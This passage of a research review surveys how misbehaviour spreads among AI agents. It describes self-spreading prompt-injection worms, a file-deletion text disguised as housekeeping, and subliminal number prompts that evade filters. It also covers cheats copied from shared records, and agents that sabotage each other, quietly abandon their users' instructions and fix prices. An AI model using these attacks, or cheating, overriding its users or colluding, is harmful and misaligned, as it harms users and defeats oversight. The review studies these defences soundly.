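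In both settings, harmful texts generally spread less well than harmless ones. No harmful ideology spread in the chain when the agents ran on Haiku, and a text meant to steal secrets failed on Haiku after repeated attempts, though it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that a harmful mind virus has to jailbreak the models it reaches, so defences against jailbreaks also slow its spread. These results are good evidence for transfer, because the models still treated harmful content differently when the request came from another agent in the middle of a conversation.

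The main exception is the text that got models to delete files, which spread on Haiku because it described the deletion as routine cleaning of a shared machine. Haiku rejected openly harmful beliefs but accepted a destructive act presented as housekeeping. Liu and colleagues had found that rewording harmful requests as ordinary work made almost no difference to the same model's behaviour. But they wrote one rewording per request, whereas here an automated search kept adjusting the text until Haiku accepted it. A model that resists a single rewording may still accept one refined over many attempts.

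### Worms in real agent software

Attacks on existing agent programs have had more alarming results. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents on a private network and succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. The worm wrote itself into a file of standing instructions and spread to other agents through shared channels. The most successful route, an add-on package that the infected agent recommended to others, worked 82% of the time. The worm spread along chains of up to five agents, and its spread weakened mainly because models reworded the text as they passed it on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports chains of three agents in each of three agent frameworks, with no human action after the first message.

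These figures do not contradict the low rates for harmful ideologies in *Mind Viruses*. An agent that installs a package may never face an openly harmful request, and in AgentWorm a carrier could try again and argue when its target hesitated. Zhang and colleagues also found that OpenClaw's own sandbox, a defence that doesn't depend on the model, stopped the worm completely. However, none of the public configurations they examined had the controls that would break the cycle of infection switched on.

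### Looking for outbreaks on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for agents, with tens of thousands active at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues first built a small imitation of it, in which a text had to infect an agent through a post and then get that agent to write another infectious post. They found posts that infected one agent, but none that spread to a second, even when the content was harmless. Agents resisted posts more than direct messages, and their reposts mixed the text with other material they had read. The one partial success came from a program that overwrote the agent's standing instructions, so the agent no longer had to copy anything faithfully.

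The researchers then searched 1.4 million real posts, collected up to 18 March 2026. They removed about half as spam for a single cryptocurrency token and selected about 35,000 by keyword. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. None of them clearly spread over several handovers.

Some attempts looked successful at first. One post asked agents to write in a particular forum and repeat the invitation in all their future posts. Many posts followed, but seven accounts wrote most of them on a synchronised schedule, and one person probably ran all seven. A few other agents joined in, then stopped soon after those accounts did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, but it had also become popular with people, who may have sent their agents to it.

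This absence says something about whether these texts could have caused an epidemic. A text takes off only if its reproduction number R is above 1. Suppose that n agents copied a post and nobody copied any of them. If copies arise independently, the chance of this is

P(no further copies) = e^(−nR)

For R = 1 and n = 3, the chance is about 5%, so a few dead ends are fair evidence that a text was not taking off. The evidence is weaker if a small number of agents do most of the spreading, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* found, because the dead ends could easily have involved none of those agents.

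It is much harder to say why the attempts failed. In a collection of public posts, an agent that read a text and refused looks the same as one that never saw it, so the result can't be credited to safety training. The 2,000 posts were also not 2,000 independent attempts, since they came from only about 400 authors, some of whom seem to have been the same person. The keyword search looked for open requests to spread something, so it would have missed texts that spread through private messages and misconduct that agents copied from one another without any planted text. Attackers on Moltbook also had little need for replication, since they could reach every agent by flooding the site with posts.

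### A short warning

The most effective defence in *Mind Viruses* was one paragraph added to an agent's standing instructions. It explained that some agents had caught ideas that spread themselves, and told the agent not to comply with any request to do something and pass the request on. With this warning, none of the four action texts spread. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the carrier to remove the text from the carrier's instructions.

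Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve texts that would overcome the warning. They ran 15 generations against Haiku, testing more than 150 texts, and the model writing the texts could read transcripts of its failed attempts. No text spread beyond the first handover, and the one surviving text that the researchers describe completed that handover only about 5% of the time. Occasionally a warned agent carried out the action but refused to pass the text on, so the warning can stop the spread without protecting every agent.

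The warning probably works because a text needs a clear request to be passed on if it is to keep spreading, and such a request matches the warning's description. Texts with only a vague request died out when a model carrying them failed to pass them on. Messages in the chain already named their sender, and the warning added what to do about them, much like the combined defences that worked for Lee and Tiwari.

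The result has two weaknesses. First, the warning describes the exact attack being tested, and the researchers bred texts against it on only one model. Second, they did not report how often warned agents refused honest requests. Agents in a team routinely pass on instructions. A lead agent may ask a teammate to use a new folder and tell the others to do the same, and an agent that took the warning literally would refuse.

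### What caution costs a team

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, had measured this kind of trade-off on older models. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, one of which controlled a robot. Partway through a normal project, an attacker sent one of the other agents a message meant to make the agents cause an explosion. The researchers tested every combination of model and defence with 12 such messages, using each message three times.

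They compared two kinds of defence. One was a general safety instruction in the system message. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of the agent safely handling a different malicious request. Each had a passive version, where the agent only refused or stayed wary, and an active version, where it also worked to stop the spread.

In a separate test, the researchers gave agents six harmless but unusual requests and counted how often they agreed. The table shows the averages over all models and the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

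| Defence | No explosion, average | Odd requests accepted, average | No explosion, GPT-4o | Odd requests accepted, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77% | 87% | 81% | 92% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% | 100% | 26% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| Passive memory | 83% | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| Active memory | 90% | 88% | 94% | 92% |

On average, the defences prevented explosions about equally well. Each average covers 180 runs, so the gap between 88% and 90% could easily be chance. The defences differed far more in their effect on cooperation. Instructions made GPT-4o refuse most of the harmless requests, while the remembered examples had almost no effect on its willingness to help. An example may show a model which messages are harmful, whereas a general instruction to beware of suspicious messages may lead it to treat anything unusual as suspicious.

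The average results do not hold for every model. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half of its runs with or without the passive memory. Instructions seemed to make GPT-3.5 less safe, lowering its share of runs without an explosion from 86% to 72% or less, though this may be noise because each condition had only 36 runs. Agreeing to odd requests is also only a rough measure of teamwork, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much work the team got done.

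*Mind Viruses* confirmed that an instruction can protect more recent models, but did not measure how the instruction affects their work on honest tasks. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test system for teams of agents that measures both how many honest tasks a team completes and how many attacks succeed. It too found trade-offs between security and performance. Neither study tested remembered examples, so the older study's most encouraging result still rests on models from 2024 and earlier.

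Hagag and colleagues tested four defences in *ORBIT*, and none worked against every attack they tried. The defences included security instructions, a monitor that checks each action, and a guardian agent that also takes earlier actions into account. The monitor and the guardian each cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points in a coding task, but they gave no measurable protection against agents that were secretly working together.

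### A bias with nothing to read

All the texts so far contained a request that a careful reader could recognise. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) spread a bias through text that never mentions it. They used subliminal prompting, in which an unrelated piece of text shifts a model's preferences. For example, a model told to love a certain three-digit number may become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers found such numbers by trying all thousand.

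They then arranged six agents in a chain, with each agent talking only to its neighbours. The first agent had instructions to favour the number and to spread its enthusiasm for it, and the others were ordinary assistants. Afterwards, the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times per conversation, and discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal.

With an average lion number, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as a model with no prior conversation, and the sixth agent about three times as often. These multiples exaggerate the effect, because the starting rate was tiny and talking about any number could raise it. Conversations about random numbers are a better baseline. Compared with those, the chosen numbers made the sixth agent name the target animal between 1.0 and 2.1 times as often, depending on the animal. The difference was statistically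 significant for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent and for three at the sixth and last. Chance alone would produce three or more significant results out of ten only about 1% of the time, so some bias probably reached the last agent, though it was weak by then.

The effect on truthfulness was smaller still. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that had made the model less accurate with numbers that had made it more accurate, using 684 questions about common misconceptions. On average, the third agent scored 73.8% with the first kind and 74.2% with the second. That gap is statistically significant but amounts to about three questions. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so discussing numbers at all lowered the score far more than the hidden bias did. The test had no random numbers for comparison, so it is unclear whether the "deceitful" numbers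 lowered truthfulness or the "truthful" ones raised it.

The method matters more than these small effects because it gets around defences that depend on meaning. A filter that checks messages for harmful content or suspicious instructions would find an agent praising a number. It might flag this as odd, but it could not detect from the words that the number biases models towards lions or false answers. Rewording the messages disrupts attacks that need an exact string of characters, but it does not help here if the number survives. Removing every number would make most working messages useless.

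The attack is also limited because the link between a number and an animal differs from model to model, so a number that biases one model may do nothing to another. Weckbecker and colleagues tested only two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and every agent in a chain ran on the same model. A team that mixes models from several developers should be harder to bias this way, though nobody seems to have tested that yet.

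## Group experiments: whether misconduct spreads without an attacker

Every text in the worm experiments came from someone who wanted it to spread. But agents on a team also constantly read each other's ordinary code, notes and results, some of which will break the rules. If teammates copy what they read, misconduct can spread without an attacker.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether reward hacking spreads between agents without an attacker. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the methods and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents on six commercial models, but four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The figures below are for that model unless another is named.

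### A test that honest code cannot pass

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, whose members could read each other's submissions from the previous round. In the first round, 33% cheated, even though there were no earlier submissions to read.

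Vaid traced this rise to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled "accepted". When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The initial cheating therefore came from how the instructions described success, not from the presence of other agents.

### What the planted records establish

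In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from live teams, where nobody controlled which agents saw what. Some problems probably tempt agents more than others, and on a tempting problem, teammates may all cheat without influencing each other. If each agent had an independent 33% chance of cheating in the first round, a team of 16 would avoid any cheating only about once in 600 rounds (0.67^16). The agents that saw only honest work were therefore probably working on problems that rarely tempted anyone. Anderson describes a similar difficulty with a real incident, in which the agents that found a shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

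To avoid this problem, Vaid planted the record. Two groups of agents worked on the same problems, but only one group saw a real cheat from an earlier experiment. The agents were fresh copies of one model, so the groups differed only in what they read and in luck. A large difference in their behaviour must therefore come from the record. Random assignment serves the same purpose in a medical trial by keeping the sicker patients from ending up in one group.

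Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%, compared with 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1 and 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. With three accepted cheats, the rates were 100%, 94% and 68% respectively. The effect is large, but comparing 94% with 4% exaggerates it, because the starting rate here was 44%, not the 4% seen in the live teams.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so misunderstanding the task does not explain why it didn't cheat.

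The author named in the record mattered less. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. In another experiment, an anonymous snippet raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. Much of the influence therefore comes from reading an example of cheating, regardless of who is named as its author. But the actual author did matter, since agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

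### What happens after a rejection

Vaid expected agents to copy a cheat because the system had approved it, and tested this by changing only the cheat's label in the record. Agents copied cheats labelled accepted far more often than rejected or unlabelled ones, but most agents still copied a cheat labelled rejected. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

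A competent reviewer did not stop the cheating either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record alongside the reviewer's verdicts, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them (34%) went on to cheat.

When agents see a cheat accepted, they learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning, which supports the idea that they took it as permission. When the cheat is rejected, agents no longer have that permission but can still see the method, and here the cheat was the only example of code that passed every test.

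*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) helps to separate the effect of a peer's bad example from the effect of learning a method. Twelve models recommended suppliers under a rule that favoured environmentally certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. Any model could see how to break the rule, so news about a peer gave it no new method. Hearing that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models, by 41 and 28 percentage points. Some of the others already broke the rule so often that their compliance had little room to fall. Still, the weak effect suggests that Vaid's agents needed the working code as well as the bad example.

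Peers can also make a model more careful. When Okamoto and colleagues mentioned that a peer had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8% to 92%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 12% to 80%.

In Vaid's teams, warnings helped most when they came before the system accepted the cheat. After an honest agent wrote in the team chat that the test was faulty and cheating was forbidden, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted. In a separate experiment with an unlabelled record and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. A note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, which seems a natural remedy if seeing the method causes much of the cheating.

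### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. None of the submissions had an "accepted" label. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

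The planted cheater can't have started most of this cheating, because at most six of the 191 unplanted agents in each network were its neighbours. An 11% rate means about 21 agents cheated in the first round, so at least 15 of them had not seen the planted cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record, which suggests that seeing honest attempts fail can be enough to prompt cheating.

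It also follows from those 15 agents that at least 8% of agents without a cheating neighbour cheated in that first round, well above the overall 2%. The 2% probably includes the networks that worked on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Comparing 44% with 2% therefore mixes the influence of neighbours with differences between problems. Cheating kept rising on the first problem, which fits the idea that it spread, but a developer couldn't assume from this that one cheater will corrupt any large team.

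In the experiments with planted records, most of the effect came from the first accepted cheat, so this kind of misconduct seems to spread more like an infection than like complex contagion, which requires repeated exposure. But the infection equation has no term for agents that start cheating on their own.

### Cheats that begin in training

In most of Vaid's experiments, the first cheat was planted. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) started with small open models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, because their automatic grader rewarded any code that appeared to pass. The researchers then showed code from these models to models without that training, and gave them different tasks.

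They derived a condition for the habit to grow. Suppose an agent reads k passing submissions, a small share x of which are cheats. The chance that it sees a cheat is about kx. If it adopts the cheat with probability θ after seeing one, and solves a task honestly with probability u when it sees none, then the share of cheats among the next round's passing submissions is roughly

x′ = (kθ/u)x

The cheat spreads when R = kθ/u is above 1, where u is the share of tasks that agents solve honestly. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 if u is 80% and 1.25 if u is 40%. The same cheat would therefore die out on easier tasks and spread on harder ones, where there is less correct code to dilute it. Hu and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments. On hard tasks, one cheat spread further among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original cheater had left, as the copied code gained more persuasive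 comments defending it.

Models varied widely in how often they copied the cheat. With ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. But when GPT-5.5 could retry problems it had first failed, it cheated on about 25% of them. This ranking looks like the reverse of Vaid's result, where Claude resisted and every OpenAI model gave in. The studies used different model versions and different cheats, so neither ranking is strong evidence about a company's training in general.

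Cheating also spread between roles. When a model that had learned to cheat acted as planner, it put cheats into its plans, and some executors carried them out. Llama 3.3 70B did so on up to 41% of problems, compared with almost none under an honest planner. Separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed, much as Vaid's agents relied on the "accepted" label.

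### Bad examples in a single model's context

A shared record is text in a model's context, so a single model reading bad examples should show some of the same effects. Afonin and colleagues found that bad examples from a narrow domain, placed in the context, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) followed this up and found that, in susceptible models, harmful answers had this effect when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. The effect also varied with the model and the content.

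A shared codebase may be a particularly effective way to pass on bad behaviour, because a model working on it is expected to continue what is already there. Changing how the shared work is described may not be enough to prevent this. In Vaid's experiments, when a header described the team record as information only, cheating by gpt-4.1 fell slightly, from 86% to 80%. However, that test measured whether the model copied cheating on the same problem, not whether cheating spread to unrelated questions.

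Vaid also tested whether the effect lasts. Agents solved one problem and then, in the same conversation, a new one with an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence therefore did not carry over to the fresh agent, and starting a fresh agent for each task may be an easy protection.

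### Personality tests before and after a game

A model that copies a cheat may not have changed in any broader way. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) looked for broader change by giving models personality questionnaires before and after the models played games with each other.

Three agents played five rounds of a game. In each round they exchanged short messages, then decided whether to cooperate with each of the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that cooperate get 3 points each and two that betray each other get 1 each. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers also used two related games, chicken and the stag hunt.

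The questionnaires had 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each of 12 traits, and a trait score was the share of answers that matched the trait. The table shows how one antisocial trait, Machiavellianism, changed in a player whose instructions only called it a competitive game player. In the mixed games, one opponent had instructions to win by any means, including lying, and the other had instructions to value cooperation.

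| Model | Three ordinary players | Mixed players | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, instructions and trait reminders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

DeepSeek became more Machiavellian even without a malicious opponent, so competition alone can shift the answers. A malicious opponent made the shift larger for DeepSeek and much larger for Llama, whose scores on the four antisocial traits rose by an average of 25 percentage points more in the mixed games. Qwen's antisocial scores mostly fell, and gpt-oss barely changed. Not all models, then, show the drift that Chang and colleagues call "misalignment contagion".

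Their remedy starts with the traits on which a model scored at least 85% before the game, most of which were cooperative. During the game, the software repeats the model's instructions and adds statements that express those traits, such as one about treating people with kindness and respect. In 33 of 40 cases, this did better than repeating the instructions alone.

The repeated instructions in this comparison told the model to be competitive, so their failure is little evidence about whether repeating a safety instruction would help. The reminders also came from the same collection of statements as the questionnaires, so they partly prepared the model for the test. The fall in antisocial scores is better evidence, since the reminders did not draw on those traits. But the reminders need to be frequent. When they appeared at only a quarter of the turns, Llama's Machiavellianism score rose by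 0.39, slightly more than with no intervention. It is also unclear how well any of these questionnaire answers predict what a model would do when another agent asks for something harmful.

### When the majority is wrong

A group can also end up in a bad state because its members follow one another, even if each would usually choose better alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. At each step, they showed one randomly chosen agent the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two positions.

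If A and B are the two positions, the group's balance is

m = (supporters of A − supporters of B) / number of agents

Almost all the models' choices fitted the same curve:

P(A) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents respond to the majority, and h measures their own bias towards A. When the majority favours B, these two influences oppose each other.

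Suppose A is the safe answer, β is 2, and there are 100 agents. The table gives the chance that the next agent chooses A, for a weak bias and a stronger one.

| Agents now choosing A | Chance of A, h = 0.1 | Chance of A, h = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4% | 8% |
| 15 | 8% | 17% |
| 30 | 23% | 40% |
| 40 | 40% | 60% |
| 50 | 60% | 77% |
| 70 | 88% | 94% |

Support for A tends to grow when the chance that a member chooses it is higher than its current share of the group. With the weak bias, a group that starts evenly split settles at about 99 supporters of A. A group that starts with 30 supporters falls to about 3 or 4 and stays there for a long time, although its members prefer A whenever opinion is evenly divided. With the stronger bias, the chance is always above the current share until nearly everyone agrees on A, so the group recovers even when it starts with very few supporters of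 A.

The bad state can exist only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

h* = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, h* is about 0.27, which corresponds to agents that choose A 74% of the time in an evenly split group. Such agents may not sound very safe to begin with. But for β = 4, agents that choose A 98% of the time in an even split can still get stuck on B. Testing agents individually, or in a balanced group, would give little warning of this.

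For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Renewable energy versus fossil fuels was outside that range for Gemma, whose agents always returned to preferring renewable energy, no matter how many started out preferring fossil fuels.

De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" to mean only that a group has settled against its own usual preference. Their agents chose between pairs of options such as cats and dogs, gave no reasons and had no memory. Nobody seems to have fitted this curve to harmful requests. If safety training gives a model a strong enough bias against complying with them, the same equation predicts that a group would recover.

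### Why the number of agents matters

The conformity model also suggests that larger groups are less likely either to fall into the bad state by chance or to leave it by chance. In the example with the weak bias, a group gets stuck in the bad state if it starts with less than about 40% support for A. If every agent first picks at random, this happens to about 17% of groups of 10, fewer than 2% of groups of 100, and practically no groups of 1,000.

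*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of group. Their agents met in random pairs, each chose one of two words, and both earned points if the words matched. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. For one pair of words, the share of runs in which GPT-4o groups agreed on the word that large groups favour rose from 60% with 3 agents to 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and essentially 100% with 1,000. The researchers simulated the larger groups using probabilities they had already extracted from the models.

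As groups became more predictable, interaction sometimes strengthened the members' original preference, created one where they had been neutral, or reversed it. For one pair of words, Llama agents preferred one word individually, but groups of six or more came to favour the other. The simple conformity model can't produce such a reversal from an even start because its bias h stays fixed, whereas an agent's choices in the word game change with what it remembers. A developer who tests a team of five could therefore wrongly predict which option a team of fifty will favour.

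Flint and colleagues stress that this is not misalignment with human values, since neither word is the right answer. Their results give developers a reason to test safety at the group size they plan to use, but don't show that larger groups are less safe.

### Safety instructions that seem to backfire

In the conformity model, an effective safety instruction would increase h and help a group avoid the bad state. Fukui (2026) reports in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that safety instructions can have the opposite effect in some languages.

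Ten agents played residents of a closed facility, where events escalated from social friction to sexual coercion and punishment of those who resisted. Fukui varied the number of agents, from none to all ten, that were instructed to refuse harmful acts, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure. Fukui scored each run on an index of "collective pathology", which rose with sexual content and private thoughts, and fell with protective remarks.

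In English, the average score fell from 1.27 when no agents had the instruction to −1.22 when all did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. Fukui attributes the difference to the kind of protection agents offered. About 89% of protective remarks in Japanese appealed to group harmony, with or without the instruction, compared with 41% in English. Such appeals for everyone to support each other may do little for the person under threat.

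However, the index is a questionable measure of harm. It counts an agent's private thoughts as a sign of pathology, even if the agent is thinking about how to refuse. In Japanese, the instruction seemed to help agents refuse. When the facility ordered residents to stay silent, 74% of agents refused if all had the instruction, compared with 52% if none did. These still count as refusals, although Fukui regards them as too collective to challenge the coercion.

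The statistical evidence for the reversal is also weak. Each condition had only 15 runs, the scores came from keyword counts, and the Japanese effect was only just significant (p = 0.038). The summary describes all four of the paper's studies as preregistered, but according to the methods section, this first one was exploratory. A larger study in 16 languages found the expected benefit in eight and either no benefit or a worse score in the rest. A test of three model families found the English benefit in all three, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model.

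The paper also leaves unclear whether the Japanese agents read the safety instruction in English or Japanese. One passage describes it as English throughout, while another includes it among the translated materials. If it was in English, part of the effect could come from mixing two languages in one prompt, and translating the instruction might remove that part.

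## Observed populations: models left to work and trade together

In the group experiments, agents had a narrow task, and researchers counted a kind of misconduct they had chosen in advance. Agents in real use can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to count. Some researchers therefore give several agents tools, goals and plenty of time, then record what they do. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares most tests of agents to exams that end in minutes or hours, whereas agents in real use may run for weeks or months. Watching agents for longer can reveal behaviour that develops slowly or that nobody expected.

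Results from an observed population are much harder to explain than results from a controlled experiment. Vaid compared agents that saw a teammate cheat with a matched group that didn't, and so could show that seeing the cheat caused more cheating. An observed population usually has no such comparison group. Ten agents that share a simulated town also affect each other, so they are closer to one observation than to ten. And the people who build the town choose each agent's goals and tools, so even "open-ended" behaviour partly reflects their choices.

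### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) avoids some of these problems by letting agents act freely but repeating many of the situations. In one test, each of three copies of a Claude model was told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a machine that all three could control, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes per model.

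Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some conflicts ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, while others ended when all but one agent gave up or all three agreed to a truce. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours, and 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

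The 98% figure is based on how the episodes ended, and the agents could behave badly before then. In some episodes, Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace. On a company's live server, this would have caused an outage or worse.

Each order in this test was ordinary and harmless on its own, and only the combination caused trouble, so an agent trained purely to refuse bad requests would have had nothing to refuse. It needed the more general caution to stop and ask when somebody kept undoing its work. It is less clear that the agents fought because their rivals were models. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access and noted that this might harm "real colleagues", so it apparently didn't know whether it was fighting people or programs. The test also had no version in which a person worked on the same server.

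### A settlement that no user had approved

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by agreeing to measure how well the program performed in each language and keep the winner. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

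This worked well as a way to stop the sabotage, and at most one of the three users could have got what they wanted anyway. But the agents treated their own agreement as sufficient authority, when the choice of language belonged to the users, who may have cared about something besides performance, such as which language their staff could maintain. Two human contractors with conflicting orders might also agree on a test, but their clients would expect to be told before either contractor dropped the job.

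The customer agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied also stopped serving their principals, but they seemed to lose track of whom they worked for, whereas the Mythos 5 agents knew what their users had asked for and conceded anyway. Anthropic's definition requires only that all the agents agree, so the contest would count as a truce. A developer who trained models to reach more truces might teach them to put peace with each other ahead of their principals. Anthropic does not say how many truces left the decision to a person and how many left it to the agents, which matters more for safety than the total number of truces.

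### Sellers that matched prices

Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, called Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is barely above cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. One said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Claude models also fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses.

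In many countries, companies that made such an agreement would be breaking the law. But the agents may not have broken any rule they were given, since Anthropic's description mentions no ban on collusion. Repeating the test with an explicit ban would show whether they ignore the rule or just don't think of it.

When the researchers removed every direct channel between the agents, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence of it, because sellers with equal costs would also reach the same price if they competed as hard as possible. Stronger evidence would be a price that stays well above cost, and Anthropic does not report that margin for this version.

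Silent collusion is at least plausible, as a short calculation shows. Suppose n sellers keep the price high and split a total profit of M equally in each round. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of M once, after which everyone drops to cost and earns nothing. If a seller values each round's profit at δ times that of the round before, keeping the price high is worth

(M/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = M / (n(1 − δ))

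This is more than M when δ is above 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without communicating, though this gets harder as their number grows. A company that monitors its agents' messages for signs of a cartel could miss one that forms this way.

### Whom agents believe

A team's safety also depends on whether its members notice when one of them is unreliable. To test this, Anthropic had a listener agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody warned the listener, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts.

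As the scout lied more, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Some delay is unavoidable, because a scout that lies in a fifth of its reports will, on average, first lie in its fifth report. The researchers allowed for this by comparing the models with a simple rule that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to ideal performance than older ones. The scouts were scripts, so the test measures how quickly a model stops trusting any bad source, not whether it trusts other models more than it trusts people.

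In another test, agents did worse if they trusted each other too little. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that, taken together, favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Agents either didn't share their own facts or dropped them once the group seemed to agree.

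Telling agents to be more sceptical might therefore protect them from a lying scout, but it could also make a team more likely to dismiss the one member that has noticed something wrong with a task.

### Are intelligence and individual alignment enough?

Anthropic concludes that good coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence or from the alignment of each agent. Its own results partly conflict with the claim about intelligence. Mythos 5 was the best model at making truces, spotting the liar and pooling facts, and Anthropic says that this last skill improves with intelligence.

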